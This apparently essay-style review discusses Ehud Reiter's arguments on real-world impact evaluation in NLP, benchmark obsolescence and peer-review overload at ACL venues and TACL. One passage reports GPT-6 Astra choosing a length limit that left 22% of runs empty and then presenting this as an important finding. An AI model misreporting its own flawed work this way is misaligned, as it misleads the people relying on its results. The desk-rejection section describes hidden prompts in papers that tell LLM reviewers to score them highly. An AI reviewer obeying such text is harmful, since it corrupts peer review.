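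In *More on evaluating impact*, Reiter (2025) praises a randomised trial of LLM tools by Becker and colleagues, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real issues in projects they knew well. They used the tools for half of the tasks, and those tasks took 19% longer. The developers nevertheless thought the tools had helped, so asking their opinion would have given the wrong answer. This is a problem for human evaluation, Reiter's specialism, because much of it consists of asking people what they think.

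Pandey and colleagues found that coding assistants saved developers a lot of time, while Becker and colleagues found that they slowed experienced developers down. Reiter explains the difference by saying that LLM tools help with some tasks and some developers but not others. This seems right, and it means that neither number is a good estimate of the general effect of coding assistants. Both numbers are also old now, and Reiter's own reasoning about obsolete models implies that we shouldn't assume current tools still slow experienced developers down.

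### How rarely NLP papers measure impact

In November 2023 Reiter argued in *We should evaluate real-world impact!* (Reiter, 2023) that people who say LLMs will revolutionise the world should support the claim with evaluations of real-world impact. In his 2025 *Computational Linguistics* article, *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, he found such evaluations in about 0.1% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the archive of NLP's main conferences and journals.

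Other surveys also found few evaluations of real-world impact. Reiter's student Mengxuan Sun systematically reviewed research on NLP in cancer care, including papers from medical journals, and found nothing close to an impact evaluation. Burden and colleagues sorted 125 papers on AI evaluation into six types and put only four of them under real-world impact. Reiter gives this survey less weight because its authors seem to have chosen the papers ad hoc.

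The 0.1% figure is low partly because Reiter counts only evaluations of systems in actual use, which excludes even careful trials of prototypes. Applied literally, this definition would also exclude the medical trial, since the participants were role-playing and nobody had deployed the chatbots as a health service. Yet Reiter calls that trial a good example of impact evaluation. A looser definition would raise the count, but probably not enough to change the conclusion.

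The figure also covers only published work. People from several companies told Reiter that they measure impact internally but cannot publish the results. The figure is therefore good evidence of what academic NLP rewards, but weaker evidence of how often anyone checks whether these systems work. Reiter thinks academics need to stay involved because companies are very reluctant to publish bad news about their own products.

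Measuring impact does not guarantee good science. Reiter mentions a study of an app that gave drivers feedback on their driving, which was inconclusive, probably because it had only six drivers. When a reader told him about an ACL conference paper on a randomised trial of LLMs in tutoring, he was pleased to see the trial but annoyed that the paper treated a p-value of 0.087 as significant. He would like impact studies to be used alongside benchmarks, user studies and qualitative research, because each kind of evaluation misses things that others catch.

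### Newer models and real work

Most of this evidence concerns models that are now old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested much newer ones on tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks and graded them by the standards it applies to employees, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

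They still count 65% as a failure, because they would reject such work from an employee or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented this as an important finding about the models it was testing. However, Fable 5.1 became good enough at making basic charts that Epoch dropped this task from the test and now partly automates it.

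In November, Hong (2026) reported results for the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models tested met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index would have been little help in choosing between them for this kind of work. Their predecessors had also been level on Epoch's tasks a month earlier, so if the tests were comparable, the ranking went out of date even faster than Reiter's argument suggests. These are a few tasks from a single organisation, though, and another employer might find a smaller gap or the opposite ranking.

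The Remote Labor Index shows how fast performance on realistic work can improve. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

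The index is a benchmark, but it avoids several of the faults Reiter complains about. The projects are real, and people judge whether the results are good enough. It leaves out how using an AI agent affects a business, so it does not measure impact as he defines it. Even so, a rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is very strong evidence of progress. Systems can be improving quickly even though many benchmarks are poor guides to usefulness. In October 2025 every agent failed at nearly all the projects, which is the kind of shared failure that Reiter finds most interesting, but much of that failure was gone in little over a year.

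### When critics understate

Working independently of Reiter, Anna Rogers and Sasha Luccioni argue in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2024) that common claims about LLMs need far more qualification than they usually get. These include the claims that LLMs are robust and that they have "emergent" abilities, which nobody trained them to have. To show that an ability is emergent, for example, researchers have to know what was in the training data, which companies often keep secret. Reiter is mostly concerned with whether systems are useful, rather than with general claims like these about what LLMs are.

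In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that NLP researchers often respond to hype by making current systems sound worse than they are. A common way to do this is to cite the failures of old models without saying that the models are old. For example, Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that adding a misleading sentence to a passage could fool systems that answered questions about it. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one of their tests. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but researchers kept citing the original result as if it described current systems.

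Slow research makes this worse. Bowman sampled ten papers on the behaviour of language models from a 2021 conference and found none about a model released after the summer of 2019. Half studied only BERT, a model from 2018. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of common sense, while a later model of much the same design scored 96%. So a reader surveying the literature will often find weaknesses of old systems reported alongside strengths of new ones.

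Bowman accepts that hype is real and harmful, but thinks understating what systems can do damages researchers' credibility. A company that can see its system working will not trust critics who say it cannot work, and may then ignore them when they correctly warn that it harms people. Understatement also leaves society less prepared for what more capable systems will do.

Reiter avoids the worst of this. He changed his mind about LLMs within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and he usually names uses he believes in along with the ones he doubts. When he discussed the medical trial in March 2026, he listed the models and said that they were obsolete and that newer ones might do better. He was less careful two months later in his article on the history of NLG evaluation, where he describes the same trial in the present tense, as a finding that "LLMs" perform much worse with human users, and does not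 say which LLMs or how old they were. Someone who read only that article could easily assume that results for GPT-4o describe the chatbots of 2026.

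## Reviewing and academic incentives: the record of editors and conferences

### The pressure to publish

Reiter traces much of the careless work in NLP to career incentives. Young researchers hear that they need a certain number of papers to start a doctorate, finish one or get a good job, so they write many quick papers instead of a few good ones. Reviewers then have too many papers to review, with little time for each, and often know little about the subject. Careless work gets accepted, and some authors come to see taking shortcuts as normal. LLMs make this worse, because people can now produce papers with very little effort and hope that a few are accepted by luck.

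In 2021 Reiter came across a discussion of a supervisor or institution that required students to have three papers at prestigious conferences before graduating. He refused to set any such number in *Publication Requirements for PhD Students*. He expected his students to form clear hypotheses, run good experiments, analyse the results honestly and attempt something new and important. He did not trust ACL acceptance as a test of these skills, because many ACL papers did not seem to him to show them and luck played a huge part in reviewing. He had published only workshop papers by the time of his own doctoral examination in March 1990.

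A student can follow this advice safely only if employers agree with it. Reiter said that Arria cared little about publications when hiring. But when Reiter urged researchers to submit their work to journals in *Publish in Journals!* (2018), a reader replied that industry recruiters value five conference papers above one or two journal papers, and that most graduates will need jobs in industry. Reiter suggested publishing the best result in a journal and the rest at conferences to keep up the number of papers, which is sensible advice but accepts that the number matters.

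### Why he prefers journals

In 2023 Reiter was an action editor at TACL, handling individual papers, and a senior area chair for the ACL conference, overseeing reviewing for a whole track. Reiter (2023) writes in *ACL vs TACL Reviewing* that an algorithm chose most of the conference's reviewers, who ranged from doctoral students to senior researchers and mostly had six papers each. At TACL he picked three experienced reviewers by hand for each paper. TACL authors also had to make the corrections he asked for, and he checked them before accepting the paper. Conference authors could ignore suggestions, and he had seen this happen so often that he had largely stopped making them.

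Readers of the 2018 post raised two problems with journals. One reader had received many bad journal reviews, including one in which the reviewer wanted every figure redrawn purely for looks. Another had worked on robots without owning any, and could afford an evaluation good enough for a conference but not for a journal. Reiter agreed that journals also produce poor reviews, but thought their best reviews improved papers much more. The point about money is harder to answer, because journals may exclude people who cannot pay for thorough experiments, much as Reiter says conferences exclude those who cannot pay to travel.

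Journals also could not review nearly as many papers as the conferences do now. *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Volume 14* (2026) lists 118 papers, while ARR received over 17,000 submissions in one cycle. In July TACL (2026) warned authors of longer waits because submissions had risen sharply and qualified reviewers were harder to find. TACL can hand-pick reviewers partly because most authors submit elsewhere.

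### What ARR's figures show

The best data on the load come from ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026):

| | January 2026 | May 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 10,518 | 17,087 | 62% |
| Reviewers | 8,633 | 10,636 | 23% |
| Area chairs | 1,415 | 1,424 | 1% |

At three reviews per paper, the average load rose from about 3.7 reviews per reviewer to 4.8. This is still below the six papers that most ACL reviewers had in 2023, but the work was unevenly spread. ARR coped by lowering the qualifications for reviewers and giving more work to authors with several submissions, which it acknowledged might make the reviews worse. That supports Reiter's claim that volume damages reviewing, though it doesn't measure the damage.

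The editors of ACL Rolling Review (ARR) and the conference chairs disagreed with Reiter about the cause. In June they described a "luxury problem" of too many good-faith, properly formatted papers from a community that was "too productive". But in September, when ARR announced a new policy, it mentioned cases of outright spam. It also said that 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record, most of whom were submitting only one paper.

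This doesn't fit well with Reiter's picture of people churning out papers. He could reply that someone who needs one paper to get into a doctoral programme is also responding to incentives, and that a single paper can be slop. But a missing record isn't evidence of motive, and ARR has not said how much of the total was spam.

The timing suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. The two big ARR cycles of 2025 received over 7,000 submissions each, so the total more than doubled in a year. Universities and employers were already asking for papers in 2025. The sudden change was probably in how easily people could write them, and Reiter blames AI tools combined with pressure to publish.

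Submissions are also growing outside NLP, where the culture of ACL conferences cannot be the cause. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal that rejected a paper unread because it had too few reviewers for its growing number of submissions.

### Invented references and invented data

The 100 desk rejections for hallucinated citations that Reiter mentions reflect worse on the reviewers than he suggests. According to ACL, reviewers caught some papers that cited non-existent works, but over 100 others passed review and were accepted. The programme chairs found these while checking the final versions before publication, using software to flag suspicious references and people to confirm that the works did not exist.

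*HalluCitation Matters* (2026) audited over 17,000 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three of the field's main conferences, and found the same problem growing. Almost 300 papers from 2024 and 2025, or just under 2%, had at least one invented reference. Half of them appeared at EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the audit.

An invented reference proves that nobody checked it, but not that the author meant to deceive. ACL rules allow authors to use LLMs to search the literature, and a careless author with genuine results can easily copy a bad reference. ACL reasonably treats this as a serious breach of ethics even when it is unintentional, but "fraud" normally implies intent.

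Invented data would be far more serious than invented references, but Reiter only suspects that it is common. He thinks it is especially hard to detect when researchers resist replication. People who let an LLM invent their references may well let it invent results too, but nobody has shown how often this happens. A reference can be looked up in a minute, but checking an experiment requires the raw data, which researchers who run human evaluations can seldom supply.

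In June Reiter complained that authors caught cheating only had their papers rejected and could submit them elsewhere. ACL's decision to send the affected papers through the normal resubmission process supports him. But penalties have been getting tougher. By September Reiter reported that authors could also lose their other submissions to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), and in October its *ARR Changelog* listed guidelines on fabricated references, written with the editors of TACL and *Computational Linguistics*.

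He also suspects that LLM-written papers have a better chance of acceptance when reviewers use LLMs, because LLMs tend to rate such papers highly. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) reports that 21% of the reviews at a recent leading AI conference were AI-generated, and that these reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. This makes it easier for a weak paper to be accepted, but it doesn't show that LLMs favour papers written by LLMs. One of Reiter's readers had seen what looked like an AI-generated review of an AI-generated paper. The review was not especially positive, but it missed the paper's incoherence.

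### Desk rejection at TACL

When Reiter became an editor-in-chief he was dubious about desk rejection. Editors had unfairly desk-rejected some of his own papers, including at TACL, and he thought authors who had worked for months deserved some feedback. By September 2026 the flood of submissions had changed his mind. He now thinks editors owe no feedback to people who send in LLM-written papers or only want a longer CV. He gives these grounds for desk rejection:

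- **Format:** The paper is too long, has unreadable figures or breaks other formatting rules. An extreme case would be a 40-page Word document that is not about NLP.
- **Multiple submission:** Another venue is already considering the paper, though editors have trouble finding this out.
- **Invented references:** TACL is still working out how to check for these.
- **Hidden prompts:** The paper contains text, usually invisible to people, that tells an LLM reviewer to rate it highly.
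- **LLM authorship:** The rules allow LLMs to help with wording, related work and brainstorming, but Reiter wants papers written by people.
- **Topic:** The paper is outside the journal's scope. Reiter is more willing to reject one that has an obvious home elsewhere.
- **Clarity:** An editor cannot understand the paper after 10 to 15 minutes. He added this ground in November.
- **Weak content:** After a similar look, an editor thinks acceptance is very unlikely.

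In some months, TACL rejects two thirds of its submissions. Many of these rejections are about format, and a second editor checks all other decisions.

Reiter admits that rejecting papers for weak content is risky, because editors are more likely to turn down an unusual paper than a small advance on familiar work, even though the unusual paper may be more useful. He has seen this happen to his own submissions. The second editor can catch a hasty mistake, but is less likely to catch a bias both editors share. The clarity rule carries a similar risk, since an unfamiliar approach takes longer to understand.

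Some readers objected to the ban on hidden prompts. One asked about a prompt that only told an LLM reviewer to use an unlikely pattern of words, so that the author could show that an LLM wrote the review. Reiter warned that any hidden prompt might lead to rejection. Another reader proposed that journals insert such prompts themselves, and Reiter said some venues were considering it. Having journals do it seems the best solution, because it would expose LLM reviews without editors having to judge which hidden prompts are innocent.

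The same reader asked how editors confirm that an LLM wrote a paper, beyond running the detection program Pangram. Reiter answered that such papers often have good sentences but disconnected paragraphs. Human authors also write incoherent papers, so this is weak evidence of LLM authorship, and it will become weaker as LLMs improve. Incoherence is still a good reason to reject a paper, so the clarity rule is easier to defend than the rule on LLM authorship.

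Some researchers want ARR to be stricter too. In *We Need to Desk Reject More and Faster*, Puerto found invented references or breaches of the rules in 4 of 12 papers reviewed for three recent conferences and workshops. Puerto calls this sample anecdotal. Puerto had reported two papers to the ACL organisers and was still waiting for an answer five days later, but desk rejection saves reviewers' time only if it comes before they have read the paper.

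### Reviewers and unfashionable methods

Reiter complains that the field is closed to new ideas, in part because some reviewers dismiss anything that does not use neural networks. Reiter has seen respected researchers recommend rejecting papers for this reason alone, and others mark such papers as outside the scope of ACL Rolling Review (ARR). The official rules do not support these judgments. ARR lists symbolic reasoning and linguistic theory among its topics, and it welcomes negative results and reproduction studies.

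In *Conference Report ACL 2025*, a researcher blogging as annefried (2025) says reviewers turned down her group's new way of creating training data mainly because it reached 57% accuracy with medium-sized models, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek reached about 61%. ARR had already told reviewers not to reason like this, so some evidently don't follow its guidelines. Her method was also neural, so the case shows a preference for the largest models rather than the specific bias Reiter describes.

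Both accounts are anecdotes from people whose own work, or whose students' work, suffered. ARR is collecting reviews and drafts that reviewers and authors agree to donate. Someone could use them to compare the scores of neural and non-neural papers of similar soundness. That comparison would still leave out the doctoral students who told Reiter they had given up on non-neural ideas before writing a paper.

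### Are fewer papers better?

Reiter thinks a good paper, such as one that wins an outstanding paper award, is 100 times as useful as a typical ACL paper, and that a great paper is 100 times as useful as a good one. He has not measured these figures, but they can help work out when one careful project is more useful than ten quick papers.

This comparison counts a typical paper as 1 and a good one as 100, and leaves out great papers. A careful project that produces a good paper with probability *p*, and otherwise a typical one, has an expected value of 1 + 99*p*. Ten quick papers with no chance of being good are worth 10, so the careful project is worth more if *p* is above 9/99, or about 9%. If each quick paper has a probability *q* of being good, the ten have an expected value of 10 + 990*q*, and the careful project is worth more only if *p* > 10*q* + 0.09. That threshold is about 19% when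 *q* is 1% and 59% when *q* is 5%. If *q* is above about 9%, no value of *p* is high enough.

Raising the value of a good paper from 100 to 1,000 would shrink the 0.09 to less than 0.01 but would not change the 10*q*. So the argument depends mostly on whether extra time makes a paper at least ten times as likely to be good. That is plausible when the alternative is LLM spam, which has almost no chance of being good, but much less so when the alternative is competent work done fairly fast.

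Studies of citations give Reiter limited support. In *Does Quantity Make a Difference?* (2015), the most productive 6.3% of researchers wrote 37% of all papers but 53% of the most-cited 1%. Their papers were nearly twice as likely as other people's to reach the top 1%, whereas a simple trade-off between quantity and quality would predict the opposite. But able researchers with money and many collaborators may write both more papers and better ones, so the study does not show that anyone would do better by writing faster. "Most productive" also meant more than eleven papers in four years, which is a modest rate compared with what ARR now handles.

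*Evolution of Cybersecurity Subdisciplines* (2025) found no clear link between how many papers authors at two security conferences had written and how often others cited their best one. But it looked only at the most productive 10% of authors, and a link is harder to see in such a narrow group. Citations are also a rough guide to value. In one scenario modelled in *Counting publications and citations* (2013), 10% of papers have a high impact and 10% are highly cited, but only 3% are both.

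Counting reviewers' time strengthens Reiter's case. At three reviews per paper, ten papers need 30 reviews and one paper needs three, even if none are resubmitted. An author who writes ten papers can list all ten on a CV, but other people do most of the extra work.

### Remedies for volume

ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has been trying for some time to make authors share the work of reviewing. According to its *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, ARR began asking for one volunteer reviewer per submission in April 2024. It later required all qualified authors to review and barred irresponsible reviewers from submitting to the next cycle. There were still too few reviewers for the submissions, so in October 2026 it began limiting how many papers it reviews.

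Each submission now needs a qualified reviewer or chair to support it. This person need not be an author, can support at most two papers, and must vouch that each is ready for consideration at a leading conference. ARR enters papers without a supporter into a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity and desk-rejects those not drawn. No author may submit more than 20 papers in a cycle, or more than five as first or joint first author.

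The service rule should work better than the caps. It makes people who want more reviews supply more reviewers, whereas a cap of five first-author papers per ten-week cycle does little to encourage slow, careful research. The supporter's promise might improve quality a little, especially as ARR can penalise people who repeatedly endorse bad papers, but it relies on the judgement of researchers from the culture Reiter criticises.

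Much of the burden falls on newcomers. A doctoral student in an established group can ask a supervisor to review, but someone working alone or coming from another discipline may have to persuade a stranger or rely on luck. ARR considered letting newcomers make their first submission without providing a reviewer, but decided it could not because most papers submitted without one in May came from people submitting only one paper. It has widened the qualifications for reviewers and proposes to match newcomers with mentors, though the mentoring scheme will take time to build.

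The people most at risk are those Reiter wants the field to welcome. For them, the lottery has one advantage over desk rejection for weak content, because a random draw does not favour conventional papers.

It may be hard to find out how well any of this works. When ACL proposed its peer review committee, it admitted that editors had rarely written detailed reports on its many experiments with reviewing because they were too overwhelmed.

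### Remedies for rigour

With fewer submissions, reviewers would have more time, but they would still not see the code and raw data where many experimental flaws lie. Reiter cites two successes, human evaluation in the WMT translation task and the registration of medical trials, and both changed how experiments were done. He contrasts translation research, which WMT influenced, with summarisation research, where ROUGE dominated for decades.

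WMT's influence was limited because its organisers controlled only their own shared task, and many translation researchers went on reporting small BLEU gains in ordinary papers for years. The medical journals had more power, because researchers who wanted to publish in any of them had to comply with the registration requirement. Registration would make it harder for NLP researchers to drop participants ad hoc or report only the best of many comparisons. It would not catch a bug in the code, and it suits planned trials better than exploratory work.

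In November 2025 Reiter found it hard to imagine NLP venues making a similar push, since ARR was struggling with submissions. Events in 2026 suggest he was too pessimistic about what they can do. ARR announced its new policy less than three months after its June letter, and its joint guidelines with the two journals on fabricated references show that the main venues can act together. ARR could, for example, require authors to deposit their raw data and evaluation materials, but so far it has used its power mainly to control the volume of submissions.

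Neither kind of rule changes what universities and employers ask for. Reiter addresses this by refusing to set paper quotas for his students, and any supervisor could do the same right away. But his students still have to compete for jobs with people whose supervisors demanded three papers.
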